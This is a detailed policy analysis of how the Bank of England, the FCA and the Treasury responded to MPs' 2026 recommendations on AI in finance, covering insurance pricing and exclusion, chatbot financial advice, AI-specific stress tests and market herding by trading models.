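In the Treasury Committee's transcript, Mutton said it was difficult to put all the emphasis on prevention and detection, and that supervision had to be about frameworks and accountability. He said it "also" had to deal with the effects of problems once they happened, and spoke of balancing prevention, detection and remediation. The word "instead" made dealing with those effects sound like a replacement for the rest of his approach.

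Mutton was borrowing from the rules on operational resilience. Those rules are based on the assumption that disruption will sometimes happen, and they require firms to prepare for it by deciding how much of it an important service can tolerate and how they would recover. This approach suits outages particularly well, because everybody notices when a payment system stops and the bank can restore it. Bad lending decisions are harder to handle this way, because nobody can begin to remedy a wrongful refusal until someone discovers it.

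Rigby's evidence gave the MPs a stronger basis for the charge. When Grady asked whether she agreed that the Bank and the FCA were monitoring AI "for now" and would "step in if something goes wrong", she answered, "Yes, we do." She then defended the current framework. The question was short and clear, and the Treasury Committee's transcript shows that she did not correct its description in the rest of her answer, though she may have been endorsing the approach in general without weighing every word of the question.

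The FCA had answered much the same question differently three weeks earlier. When Hillier asked whether the regulators were waiting for something to go wrong before they acted, Geale described the tests and controls that firms must have in place under the Consumer Duty. Geale knew more than Rigby, a minister, about how the FCA supervised firms, so Rigby's answer is better evidence of what the Treasury thought the regulators were doing than of what they did.

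Hall came closest to describing a policy of waiting, though only for the FPC. He said AI might cause systemic risk through major institutions, through important markets such as government bonds, or through services such as payments. He called these "hypothetical future worlds" and said the FPC was watching them. Its job was to check whether risks were growing as it expected and whether it had missed any, after which "we will respond". He said firms and their day-to-day regulators were the first line of defence.

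There is a case for that order, because a committee responsible for the whole system should not recommend remedies for every danger it can imagine, and would not know what to recommend for a danger that was still unclear. But the FPC has acted early before. When it recommended its limit on high loan-to-income mortgages in June 2014, it said that household debt was not an imminent threat and described the measure as insurance. It could do so because it had decades of data on how mortgage lending goes wrong and an obvious number to cap. It had neither for AI, which is a good reason to be cautious about rules and to collect the data faster.

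### The rebuttals

Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported the MPs' "wait and see" charge on the day they made it, and that Hillier lacked confidence in what she had heard. In a mild first response, a written answer carried in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services*, the government said its "current assessment, shared by the regulators" was that the framework could regulate AI effectively. It promised to keep working with the regulators to monitor the risks.

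By April 2026 all three authorities had rejected the "wait and see" label outright. Wiles reported that the Treasury said it supported safe adoption, not adoption at any cost, and that risks should be managed proactively. Five months earlier, a Treasury minister had accepted a description very close to "wait and see". The FCA pointed to its supervision and testing services.

Breeden's letter was the most detailed of the replies. She wrote that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified". She argued that it had done far more than wait, described several years of work, and concluded that "we have invested heavily in analysing the current and future risks".

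The sentence is true but does not address the MPs' objection. They complained that the authorities kept studying the risks without doing enough to reduce them, and a large investment in analysis is consistent with that complaint. They had not accused the Bank of ignoring AI, and they already knew about the survey and the Consortium from the witnesses.

### Which activities limit risk

Much of the work that Breeden described does not by itself require any firm to change what it does. This is true of the survey, the Consortium, the market intelligence meetings and the Bank's work with overseas regulators, and also of the FPC's monitoring. In April 2026 the FPC judged that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". It responded by asking the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in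 payments and financial markets.

Some of the other work offers firms optional help. An AI taskforce under the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which the authorities work with industry, published a review of existing guidance in May 2025. It later produced a model for dividing security responsibilities between banks and their AI suppliers, and two cyber-attack scenarios for firms to use in their own tests. A bank that adopted all of this would be safer. The FCA's testing services improve the products of the firms that take part, and the published results may influence other firms.

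Supervision is how regulators can stop a firm, because the PRA can require a bank to hold more capital and the FCA can restrict a firm's business. Making AI a supervisory priority therefore does more than holding roundtables, provided that supervisors challenge firms as well as learn from them. In October 2025 Geale could not name a case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management of AI was inadequate. Grady had put that question to all four witnesses, but only Geale answered, so Mutton, who represented the Bank, did not say whether the PRA had ever done so.

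"Wait and see" is therefore an unfair description of the PRA's approach to large banks, which must already validate their models and answer questions about them. It is a fairer description for small lenders that those principles don't cover, because the FCA is likely to learn about their mistakes from complaints. It fits the FPC best, by Hall's own account.

Observing firms can also lead to action, though slowly. Firms applied for the first tests in the summer of 2025, and the FCA did not publish its examples of good and poor practice until October 2026. A delay of more than a year may be acceptable for a credit model that a bank reviews every year, but it is long for a technology that reached 80% of surveyed firms between one survey and the next.

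The authorities have not explained when they would move from monitoring to intervention. Breeden did not tie her phrase "when justified" to any indicator. The FPC has named the four areas it monitors: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyber threats. But she did not say in her letter what change in any of them would prompt a recommendation.

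The 2026 survey would make it possible to choose a threshold. The FPC could say, for instance, that it would formally review its approach if more than a certain share of large trading firms let AI agents execute trades without a person's approval. Hall might object that the next danger could come from somewhere nobody is measuring, which is a reason not to rely on one number. But a threshold for a review would not restrict what the FPC could do, and MPs could check whether the authorities had kept to it.

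They would also need more recent figures. The survey runs every two years, and the next is due in 2028. Asking the largest banks and trading firms a few questions about agents every six months would take less work than the full survey, and would cover the institutions whose mistakes could spread furthest.

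## Consumers priced out by AI or advised by chatbots

A survey of financial firms cannot count people whom no firm will serve, and it does not cover technology companies whose chatbots answer questions about pensions. The January 2026 report raised both problems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, but none of its three recommendations deals directly with either. The authorities' witnesses came closest to admitting that existing rules might not be enough when they discussed these two problems.

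### How finer data breaks up a pool

Accurate data can leave people without insurance, as an invented example shows. Suppose an insurer with no overheads or profit sells health cover to 100 people. Ninety are healthy and claim an average of £200 a year each. The other ten have long-term conditions and claim an average of £2,200. The insurer cannot tell the two groups apart, so it charges everyone £400 a year, which covers the £40,000 in total claims.

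A rival then buys better data, identifies 60 of the healthy customers and wins them over by offering cover for £250. The first insurer now has 30 healthy customers and ten ill ones. Claims across the 40 average £700, so it has to raise its price to that level. The remaining healthy customers leave as soon as another insurer can identify them. The last ten must pay £2,200 each, and some of them cannot. No insurer has refused them or misjudged their risk. Total claims are still £40,000, but once competition has cut the healthy customers' price to £200, the ten ill customers bear £18,000 of the cost that the other 90 used to pay.

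Finer data can also lower the price for some people. If four of those ten only looked ill on the old data, their price would fall from £2,200 to £200, and the price for the other six would rise to about £3,530.

A lender that identifies a risky applicant will often refuse the loan rather than charge more, because a higher interest rate makes the loan harder to repay.

Wachter told the Treasury Committee in June 2025 that insurance is a bet between customer and insurer, and that with the new tools "one side starts to cheat", because the insurer knows everything about the customer, who knows nothing about the insurer. Lawrence thought pooling had made obvious sense for merchants insuring ships, but that insurance makes no sense when people in effect insure only themselves. Society starts to care somewhere between these extremes, perhaps at a different point for life insurance than for pet insurance.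 This framing seems right, since few people think a reckless driver should pay the same as a careful one.

### A question that nobody owned

Glen described this mechanism to the FCA's witnesses when they appeared before the Treasury Committee in October 2025. He said that a firm that wants a profit will probably want to exclude "a long tail of consumers", and that AI can help it do so by inferring things about people. Rusu replied with her example of the well-paid applicant from a high-crime postcode, whom a firm could accept if it had more data. She concluded that the more a firm knows, the better it will be at offering credit or insurance. That would benefit the firm and the four people in the example whom the old data misjudged, but not the other six.

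Glen also worried about firms that could use better data but still relied on crude assumptions about postcodes. Rusu said that some firms might already be doing this, and that the FCA could identify it from outcomes for vulnerable customers and from supervisory intelligence.

Dean asked about life insurance that gets more expensive the month after a customer walks too little. Geale said firms must explain such terms before the customer buys, and that people can choose a policy that ignores their step count. But that policy may not stay affordable, as the invented pool shows. If fit people take the tracked policy for its discount, those who keep the ordinary policy will cost more to insure on average, and its price will rise, even for a fit person who values privacy.

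Geale conceded that data might get "so strong" that people from certain communities were at risk of exclusion. He called this "a social policy question", because the FCA cannot force insurers to insure. He said the FCA talks regularly to the Treasury and can raise risks outside its remit in its perimeter report. The Consumer Duty does not solve the problem either, since a premium that accurately reflects someone's illness may be fair value and still be unaffordable.

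He slightly understated the FCA's powers. Since January 2022 its rules have stopped home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. Financial Institutions News reported that the government's Motor Insurance Taskforce suggested the FCA could consider limiting the risk factors insurers use or requiring insurers to publish their pricing models.

Still, the larger choices belong to government, which has made some before. Insurers have not been allowed to set premiums by sex since December 2012, although young men have more car accidents than young women. Insurers have agreed with the government not to use most predictive genetic tests. Since 2016 a levy on home insurers has subsidised cover for houses at high risk of flooding. All three measures put people back into a shared pool at some cost to everyone else in it.

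Three weeks after Geale spoke, Jim Dickson, a Labour MP, reminded the minister, Rigby, at the Treasury Committee that the FCA's chief executive had warned that personalised pricing could make some people uninsurable. Rigby agreed that this mattered for financial inclusion. She pointed to the Consumer Duty and to the Equality Act 2010, which forbids insurers from discriminating on grounds such as ethnicity. When Dean asked about step counts, she said that ethical boundaries already existed. She said she was "not overly concerned" about insurers excluding people they knew to be high-risk, because the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime ensured accountability.

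The regulator had said exclusion was partly a matter for government, and the minister cited the regulator's rules in reply. Neither said who would decide how much sorting of customers is too much.

Hillier asked whether the country might need laws on data retention, since insurers would still hold people's health data if regulators later decided to restore pooling. Rigby talked about looking out for future risks and did not say whether the Treasury would consider such a law. Data protection law already requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need, but an insurer that sets prices by blood pressure can say it still needs that data.

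### What the Equality Act can catch

The Equality Act protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex, but not poverty. Insurers may take account of age or disability if they rely on relevant and reliable evidence about risk. The Act also bars firms from using apparently neutral factors that put a protected group at a disadvantage, unless they can show that doing so is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Accurate pricing is probably such an aim, so a firm would often have a defence.

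Wachter gave the Committee a simplified example of how AI might exclude new groups. Most London landlords do not allow pets, so a Londoner with a dog is more likely to own a home. A model might learn that dog owners repay their loans, and so turn down applicants without dogs. It would be using dog ownership as a proxy for wealth, though nobody intended it, and the law does not protect people without dogs.

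Even where the Act applies, discrimination may go unnoticed. Andreeva said banks were so afraid of being accused of discrimination that they had stopped collecting most data on protected characteristics, and so could not check their results. She also said equality law prevented them from using such data for monitoring. The law is less strict than that, because data protection rules specifically allow firms, under certain conditions, to process data on ethnicity or health to check that they treat people equally. But practitioners had told her that banks would not dare to ask customers for this data even if the law allowed it. She suggested a shared "golden sample" of data on which lenders could test their models.

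Wachter wanted to make bias testing mandatory. She had helped develop a test that compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of those accepted, after allowing for legitimate differences such as income. Regulators would have to say which tests to use, because she had found that two-thirds of the common ones did not comply with UK and European equality law. Most came from the United States, where the law is different.

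### The FCA's research on bias

When asked whether the FCA published anything that would let outsiders judge its work on exclusion, Geale cited a research note on insurance that had found no evidence of systemic bias. He thought it was from "last year", but it is unclear which note he meant. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* (Barakov, Barrett and colleagues) fits best, but it seems to have come out around December 2025, after he spoke. It states that the FCA had not previously analysed prices by ethnicity. The FCA had asked the major motor insurers how they avoided unlawful discrimination, and their answers had not suggested any. Geale may have been thinking of that.

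The research was a response to *Discriminatory pricing*, in which the consumer charity Citizens Advice had suggested that people of colour might be paying £250 a year more than White people for car insurance. A later version, based on 20,495 people who had sought debt advice, put the gap at £307, but did not account for where they lived or how much they were likely to claim.

Barakov and colleagues had much better data, covering 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57% of the market. Insurers do not record ethnicity, so the researchers used census figures for each policyholder's neighbourhood, typically 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They then compared premiums after allowing for the insurer's own estimate of each policy's claims costs, the customer's age, whether the area was urban, and details of the policy.

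Before these adjustments, drivers in Luton, where 43% of people in the local areas covered by the data were from minority ethnic backgrounds, paid almost £300 more than the comparison. Afterwards, the unexplained difference was £28 on an average premium of £627. In Ipswich, where the minority ethnic share was 6%, it was £4. The remaining gap was small but statistically significant, and the researchers could not say what caused it because they had not seen the insurers' algorithms. The FCA concluded that differences in risk "overwhelmingly explained" the differences in price.

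This is good evidence against large-scale overcharging, but the main adjustment relies on the insurers' own estimates of risk. If those estimates were too high in some areas, the adjustment would hide the error. The researchers found that the estimates broadly moved in line with actual claims, but they could not repeat the main analysis using actual claims because 53% of those figures were missing or zero.

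Rusu mentioned research on bias in mortgages that she said had appeared a couple of weeks earlier. She may have meant a later article than *An empirical analysis of pricing differences by demographic characteristics*, which the FCA published in February 2025. In that paper, Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues (2025) matched the FCA's mortgage records with a consumer survey, using dates of birth and postcodes, which gave them 12,296 mortgages. They trained a model to predict the interest rate from features of the loan and the borrower. Sex, ethnicity, age, sexual orientation and health had little or no effect on its predictions. The median rate was 0.1 percentage points higher for people with a health condition, but this seemed to reflect the types of mortgage they had.

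The study could not explain why they had those mortgages, which is the question that matters for exclusion. It covered only people who had obtained a mortgage, and the researchers said they could not rule out problems with the products available to different groups. The motor study likewise covered only people who had bought a policy, so it would not include a driver who gave up the car after seeing a quote for £2,000.

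The two studies also test for unjustified price differences, whereas the ill customers in the invented pool lose their cover because their price accurately reflects their risk. A finding that premiums closely follow risk is therefore reassuring about bias but, if anything, a reason to worry about exclusion.

### The insurance pricing work promised for 2026

Geale told Glen that the FCA would look at how AI interacts with insurers' pricing models. He expected this to be among its insurance priorities for 2026, and said the FCA would go into a series of firms and ask "exactly how they go about this".

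The FCA published its *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) for insurance in February, as planned. The document includes an evaluation of the risks and opportunities of AI in underwriting, claims and services to consumers. The evaluation could cover pricing, since underwriting means deciding whom to insure and on what terms, but its description does not mention pricing models. The FCA also plans to identify barriers to adoption. According to the insurance blog Burning Cost (2026), the document's timeline placed an AI review in the first quarter of 2026, to discuss with the industry how to "remove barriers to encourage safe use".

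That project is noticeably softer than the one Geale had described to MPs. The FCA does not appear to have published findings from it by early December 2026. Over the same period, the FCA was consulting on whether to scrap three of the returns in which insurers report their pricing practices. Those returns were not about AI, but they were a regular source of information on prices.

The FCA could measure exclusion directly if it collected quotes as well as sales. Price comparison websites, which it regulates, can see how many insurers decline to quote for a customer and the lowest price offered. If the number of people with no affordable offer rose as insurers adopted new data, ministers would have firm evidence on which to base the social policy decision that Geale had left to them.

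### When advice needs a licence

Dickson told Rigby that people were using ChatGPT for financial advice that would need FCA authorisation if it came from anyone else. That slightly misstates the law, which makes no exception for chatbots. The difficulty is deciding when a chatbot's answer counts as advice.

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business needs authorisation to carry on a regulated activity in the UK. A Treasury order lists these activities, which include advising investors on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, such as a named share, fund or pension. The order has a similar entry for mortgages. General information, generic advice (such as that shares tend to beat cash over long periods) and advice on ordinary savings accounts do not count as regulated advice.

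A chatbot therefore does not need a licence to explain how a pension works. If it tells a user to move a pension into a named fund, that looks much more like regulated advice. But the developer could argue that the chatbot is a general-purpose tool, that users are warned not to rely on it, and that nobody is being advised. The order also excludes some advice from overseas firms that customers approach on their own initiative, which might help an American company. No UK court seems to have settled these points.

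An authorised adviser must check that a recommendation suits the customer. If it does not, the customer can complain to the ombudsman, and may get compensation if the adviser has gone out of business. The user of a general chatbot normally has none of these protections. Wachter told MPs that people who lose money on wrong investment advice usually cannot recover it, because the law in most cases does not compensate purely economic loss. She asked who should be liable when the advice came from AI.

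Rigby told Dickson that the FCA was looking at how consumers used these tools, but would not comment on enforcement. McCloskey said the first step was to make people aware that they were not getting regulated advice or the protections that come with it. The second was to help authorised firms offer something better, including through "targeted support", a scheme due to start in April 2026 that would let firms suggest products to groups of similar customers without a full individual assessment.

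Both steps are sensible, particularly since only 9% of people take financial advice, according to Rigby. But neither changes what a general chatbot is allowed to say. The authorised firm in Rusu's testing example had to stop its chatbot from answering questions about personal circumstances, but its customers can put the same questions to ChatGPT, which may well answer them.

### The Online Safety Act

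According to Regulation Tomorrow, the FCA welcomed the plan to bring AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act 2023 and promised to work with ministers and Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, to make the regulation effective. Ofcom had said in 2024 that the Act already covered some chatbots, such as those that search the web, so the plan mainly affected chatbots that the Act did not yet cover.

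The Act would do very little about bad financial advice, whether or not the plan had become law by December 2026. Its main duties are to deal with illegal content and to protect children from harmful content, and these do not cover advice telling a 60-year-old to put a whole pension into one technology fund.

The Act could help in limited ways. The offences it covers include fraud, so it might apply if a chatbot steered people towards a scam. They also include carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation, but to use that offence, Ofcom would first have to establish that the chatbot's answer was regulated advice, and it is unclear whether such answers are. The FCA's welcome for the plan therefore mostly did not address MPs' concern about misleading advice.

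### Pressure to move the perimeter

By the autumn the argument had moved to the FCA's regulatory perimeter. Hughes (2026) reported on 2 September, in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, that peers had challenged the FCA over whether to regulate platforms such as ChatGPT. Eight days later, Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* that the FCA was considering a review of whether its perimeter needed to expand as more consumers turned to AI. The FCA had already planned to review the perimeter after the Mills Review in July.

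The FCA's November expectations on AI agents may not cover the case Dickson raised a year earlier, because a chatbot that only answers questions is not necessarily an agent. The FCA does not appear to have announced any change to the regulatory perimeter by early December.

It could not make such a change alone, because a Treasury order lists the regulated activities. Ministers would also have to consider that, if every answer about a pension required authorisation, developers might block the subject altogether. Many of the 91% who take no financial advice would then lose an often useful source of help. A narrower rule could apply only when a chatbot recommends a specific product to someone who has described their circumstances.

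The FCA can explain the present law without waiting for the Treasury. It already publishes guidance on which activities need authorisation, and it could add examples of chatbot answers that would and would not require it. Developers would then know what to prevent, and the FCA would find it easier to act against a developer that ignored the guidance.

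## Stress testing for shocks caused by AI

The Committee's second recommendation was that the Bank and the FCA run stress tests specific to AI, so that firms would be ready for a shock that could affect everyone at once. FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis* reported the MPs' warning that AI trading systems could amplify "herd behaviour" in an economic shock, with many firms making similar automated decisions.

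By early December 2026 the Bank had agreed to include advanced AI in its next test of cyber and operational resilience, in 2027. It had not decided whether to test how markets would cope with a crash that AI caused or worsened, though such a test would be closer to what the MPs had asked for.

### The tests that already existed

The Bank's best-known stress test measures capital, which absorbs a bank's losses. The Bank describes a deep recession, and the largest banks work out how much they would lose and whether they could keep lending. The 2025 test included a severe global supply shock. The Bank has since switched from running this test every year to every two years.

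CBEST tests one firm's defences against hackers. Specialists research who is likely to attack the firm and how, and security testers then imitate those methods against the firm's live systems. The exercise shows whether the firm can keep intruders out, notice them and respond. The firm then has to fix any weaknesses the test finds.

Hall told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the cyber stress test, which the Bank ran in 2024, assumes an important service has already gone down and examines how firms would recover. A firm needs a back-up that can handle the normal volume of work, and if the back-up is pen and paper, "you are not going to be able to do it". The test also brings firms together, because the best decision for one may be bad for the system. After an attack on one bank, for example, other banks may cut their connections to it. Each has good reason to wait before reconnecting,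 but if they all wait, customers' payments stay stuck.

The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in November 2024, tested markets. About 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms told the Bank what they would buy, sell and borrow during ten days of turmoil. By comparing their answers, the Bank found problems that no single firm could have seen, such as some funds expecting to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them.

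None of these tests had used an AI-specific scenario. Mortgage Solutions (2026) noted in January that the Bank and the FCA ran no AI-specific cyber or market stress tests. When John Grady asked Hall whether anyone had done contingency planning for an AI-driven market crash, Hall pointed to the system-wide exercise. He said it "was not on AI", but that the Bank could definitely apply an AI-driven scenario to a similar test in future, which "could be pretty valuable".

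### A trading model that works too well

Hall expected high-frequency and quantitative market making, in which computers continually offer to buy and sell, to be among the first areas to adopt the newest AI. He said this was already happening, at an early stage. He worried that a trading model might have a flaw, but also that one might turn out to be "incredibly successful".

Suppose an AI model is better than its rivals at judging what a bond is worth. The firms that use it make money and trade more. Firms with other methods lose money, and either copy the model or stop trading. For a time the market works better, because prices quickly reach the model's estimate of fair value. But almost everyone now trades the same way, and few firms remain that would buy if the model's users all needed to sell, a condition Hall called brittleness.

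His example was Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. LTCM specialised in pairs of similar investments whose prices had drifted apart. In a simplified case, two bonds that should be worth the same trade at £100 and £98. The fund buys the cheaper one, bets against the more expensive one, and earns £2 when the prices meet. If the fund has only £3 of its own money behind the trade and has borrowed the rest, it loses everything when the gap widens to £5, even if the prices meet a month later.

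The Asian financial crisis and Russia's default widened many such gaps at once. Hall argued that LTCM's model "did not become wrong". The fund had taken far too much risk, and other traders held similar positions. Fourteen banks and securities firms put $3.6 billion into the fund to prevent a disorderly collapse.

The authorities would have to monitor concentration and diversity across the market to spot this danger. Hall admitted that this was "quite hard for us to monitor" but said they had to do it.

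### How herding makes a fall worse

Herding can begin with rules that are sensible for each firm. For example, ten firms might hold the same bond, and each firm that sells its holding might lower the price by 0.5% of its starting level. Bad news then lowers the price by 2%.

If the firms use different models, one might sell after a fall of 2%, another after 3%, and another after 4%. When the first firm sells, the total fall reaches 2.5%, which is not enough to trigger the next sale, so the selling stops.

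If all ten firms use similar models that sell after a fall of 2%, they all sell at once. Their sales take another 5% off the price, for a total fall of 7%. The news and the bond are the same in both cases, and every firm followed a reasonable rule for limiting its losses, but the crash is worse here because the firms' rules are alike.

Firms that borrowed against the bond then have to give their lenders more cash or collateral, because the bond is worth less. They may sell other investments to raise the cash, pushing down the prices of those investments too.

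Computers have traded by rules like these for decades, and people herd as well. AI could make herding more likely if many firms bought a model from the same supplier, trained their own models on the same data, or gave their models the same goal. Trading agents might independently learn that selling before everyone else is profitable. Machines that react in a fraction of a second also leave people little time to decide that the price has fallen too far and start buying.

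A kill switch protects a firm from its own faulty model but offers less protection against herding. If ten firms switch off their trading systems in the same minute, they stop buying as well as selling, and anyone else who needs to sell may find no buyer.

### A flaw that appears only in a crisis

Hall's worry about flawed models drew on the mortgage securities of 2008, which had relied on borrowers in different places not all defaulting together.

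The estimated risk depended heavily on that assumption. Suppose two borrowers each have a 5% chance of defaulting, and a security loses money only if both default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of a loss is 5% of 5%, or one in 400. If both borrowers default whenever one does, the chance is one in 20, which is 20 times higher, even though neither borrower is more likely to default.

If an AI trading model relied on a correlation like this, its record of profits would give no warning.

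A stress test can check for such a weakness by running the model under conditions it has not encountered before. Hall also suggested adversarial testing, in which one AI system searches for situations where another fails. This seems promising because people tend to test for the crises they remember. A firm can run adversarial tests on its own model, but testing one model can't show how many firms' models would interact.

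Chris Coghlan wondered whether any of this could help. From what he had heard, "we are doomed anyway", and a crash that did not freeze credit might even be healthy in the long run. Hall replied that the FPC aimed to build resilience, and that UK households, companies and banks were fairly strong, so a shock need not be as disastrous as in 2007 and 2008. Thinking through scenarios in advance would let the FPC be more "frontfooted" than if it just said the subject was complicated.

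### What the Bank agreed to do

In the Bank's letter of 1 April 2026, Sarah Breeden answered the recommendation. She agreed that stress testing and scenario analysis were "valuable tools" for understanding AI's risks and opportunities, particularly when its future was so uncertain. She supported this with a footnote citing Hall's evidence to the MPs. She then described three pieces of work.

The Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI investment, development and adoption might affect the economy and the main financial markets. She said this would help the Bank's wider stress testing, including system-wide exercises, cover a broad range of plausible outcomes.

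It was also working to include AI scenarios in "various forms of cyber and operational testing". She did not name the tests or give dates.

The Bank was developing simulations with authorities abroad to learn when AI trading agents might herd and make a market shock worse. The research might also explore how to prevent this, for instance by changing the goal an agent is set to pursue (its objective function). A developer could penalise an agent for selling heavily into a falling market. But a firm that did this alone might lose money to rivals that did not, so firms would probably need a rule or an agreement among themselves.

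Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) made the Bank's scenario analysis and simulations sound much like what the Committee had requested, but the letter did not commit to a dedicated AI stress test. In the scenario analysis, Bank staff work out what might happen. In the simulations, researchers set up software to act as the traders. A hedge fund would not have to do anything for either project, and would learn about its own weaknesses only if the Bank published results that applied to it.

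The MPs said they wanted to build "firms' readiness". A market stress test can do that because firms have to take part. The Bank could give the largest trading firms the same sequence of price falls and ask each to report what its models would sell. It could then add up the sales, estimate how far they would push prices down, and send the new prices back for a second round. Both the Bank and the firms would then know whether the models were likely to sell together.

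There was a reasonable case for doing the analysis first. A scenario has to be specific enough for firms to calculate their losses, and Hall had said the Bank could apply one "as these risks evolve and we are able to think of a scenario". If few firms used advanced AI to trade, a large exercise in 2026 might also have found little. But Breeden did not make this case in her letter. She was sympathetic to the Committee's recommendation but neither accepted nor rejected it, and she did not say what would have to change before the Bank ran a test.

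### The FCA's answer

The Committee had also addressed the recommendation to the FCA. Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the FCA's reply mentions no plan for an AI stress test. The closest point is about cyber resilience. The FCA said that AI's effects on national resilience needed a "system-wide response", and that it was exploring new ways to contribute. Its concerns included the harm that hostile groups could do by using AI against the UK's cyber infrastructure.

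This is a fair point about cyber-attacks, which a financial regulator cannot deal with alone, but it does not answer a recommendation about market shocks. The FCA, not the Bank, supervises many of the asset managers, hedge fund managers and trading firms whose models might lead them to trade the same way at once. The FCA had worked with the Bank on the first system-wide exercise, so the two could run an AI version the same way.

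### The FPC's view of AI agents

The FPC first set out the four AI-related dangers it monitors in a report in April 2025. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore referred to the FPC's remit and this report when he answered a question about AI in lending and insurance decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

A year later the FPC compared the evidence with each of the four dangers. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee found little sign that firms were using the more advanced kinds of AI for core decisions such as whom to lend to or what to trade. An important reason was that firms thought the systems were too hard to interpret and predict, and that the risks therefore outweighed the benefits.

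A commercial judgement was holding the risk down, but that judgement could change as soon as the technology improved. The FPC recognised that adoption might then "accelerate significantly".

The FPC also explained that it had requested further work on AI agents because it could not leave the matter to firms. A firm that gives an agent control of payments or trades gets the savings, but other people bear part of the harm (an externality) if fraud rises or markets become more prone to sharp moves. This is probably also the best argument for a system-wide test, because a firm that tests only itself has no reason to count the losses it causes to others.

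At the same meeting, the FPC said that firms' own stress tests should include sudden price changes and a breakdown in historical correlations. It was responding to the war in the Middle East, not to AI, but a firm that followed the advice might find that its trading model relied on correlations that would not last, which was the lesson Hall drew from 2008.

In her letter to the Committee, Breeden wrote only that the Bank was keeping its technology-agnostic approach under review. She went further in a speech two months later, in June 2026. Hedgeweek reported that she suggested AI agents could require dedicated regulation, because supervision that assumes continuous human oversight may become harder to maintain. Radmore writes in *BoE speaks on agentic AI* that Breeden discussed cyber-attacks, trading and payments, and called for strong policy frameworks, scenario analysis and cooperation.

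The FPC discussed AI agents again in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the FPC still considered their use in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. The FPC warned that agents could make deposits and investments move faster, even if each agent worked as intended. For example, if a million savers had agents that always sought the best interest rate, a bank whose rate fell slightly behind could lose a large share of its deposits in an afternoon. Banks hold cash for withdrawals on the assumption that many customers will be slow to move their money.

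The FPC found it unclear who would be liable, and who would compensate the customer, when an AI agent's payment went wrong. Some firms had already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. A bank that receives an instruction from an agent has to know which system sent it, whom the system represents and what that person has authorised.

The Bank is running the simulation work, now named Project Logos, with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. AI agents act as portfolio managers in simulated markets, and researchers study how they behave. Unlike a stress test, the simulation lets researchers run the same crisis many times and change one thing at a time, such as how many agents share a model. But firms may use quite different agents from those in the simulation, with different instructions and limits. The Bank could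 use the project to decide what to ask firms, but would still need to get the answers from them.

### A fall in the value of AI companies

AI could also cause a crisis among investors who do not use it. Harriett Baldwin asked Hall in October 2025 whether the high price of AI companies' shares was a greater risk than the others the hearing had covered. He replied that they had spent a long time on hypothetical dangers, but that "the imminent potential risk is from valuations".

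The companies' revenues had risen very fast, which explained much of the increase in their share prices, and Hall did not say that the shares were overpriced. But the prices reflected an expectation that this growth would continue, and investors around the world had a great deal of money in the same few companies and their chip and energy suppliers. If optimism faded, many investors would lose money at the same time.

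In December 2025 the Bank called the valuations of AI-focused companies "particularly stretched", according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. Breeden explained in her letter that these companies had paid for most of their data centres and chips from profits and share sales, but were borrowing more and more. The borrowing mattered because lenders bear the loss if a company cannot repay its debts, and they may then cut lending to others, whereas a fall in its share price loses shareholders money but leaves nobody with a debt to repay.

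AI could damage borrowers in other industries too. Early in 2026 investors sold shares in software companies because they feared AI would take those companies' business. Private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders to companies, had lent heavily to the software sector. The FPC noted in March that a sharp fall in AI-related prices could make it harder for UK companies to raise money.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported the Bank of England's November estimate that AI-related bond issues by the largest technology companies would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the FPC described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought stress in one area was increasingly likely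 to spread to another.

This was the only kind of AI-related market shock that the Bank had begun to test with firms. Its second system-wide exercise, on private markets, was under way in 2026 and due to finish in 2027. According to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), the scenario was a global supply and geopolitical shock leading to a deep recession, and it included a fall in AI valuations and a setback to the technology's development. It was probably the same scenario that Lyon described in *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (2026), in which world trade fractures, inflation soars and UK output collapses.

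The exercise should show much about who would lose money if AI companies disappointed investors. But AI is only one element of the wider recession it simulates, so the effect of AI will be hard to isolate. The exercise is also not designed to test whether trading models make the same trades at the same time. A fund that uses no AI could take part and still report large losses on its loans to technology companies.

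### AI and cyber-attacks

The authorities' views changed fastest on cyber-attacks. Rusu told MPs in October 2025 that AI increased the speed, volume and sophistication of attacks, and mentioned deepfakes and phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. But she thought security software had improved incrementally, and did not see "a massive step change" in the technology. Mutton said cyber-risk and other operational risks were becoming as important as conventional financial ones. He was not responsible for the Bank's own cyber-security, and could not tell Baldwin whether its back-up plan was pen and paper. She said this did not sound very reassuring.

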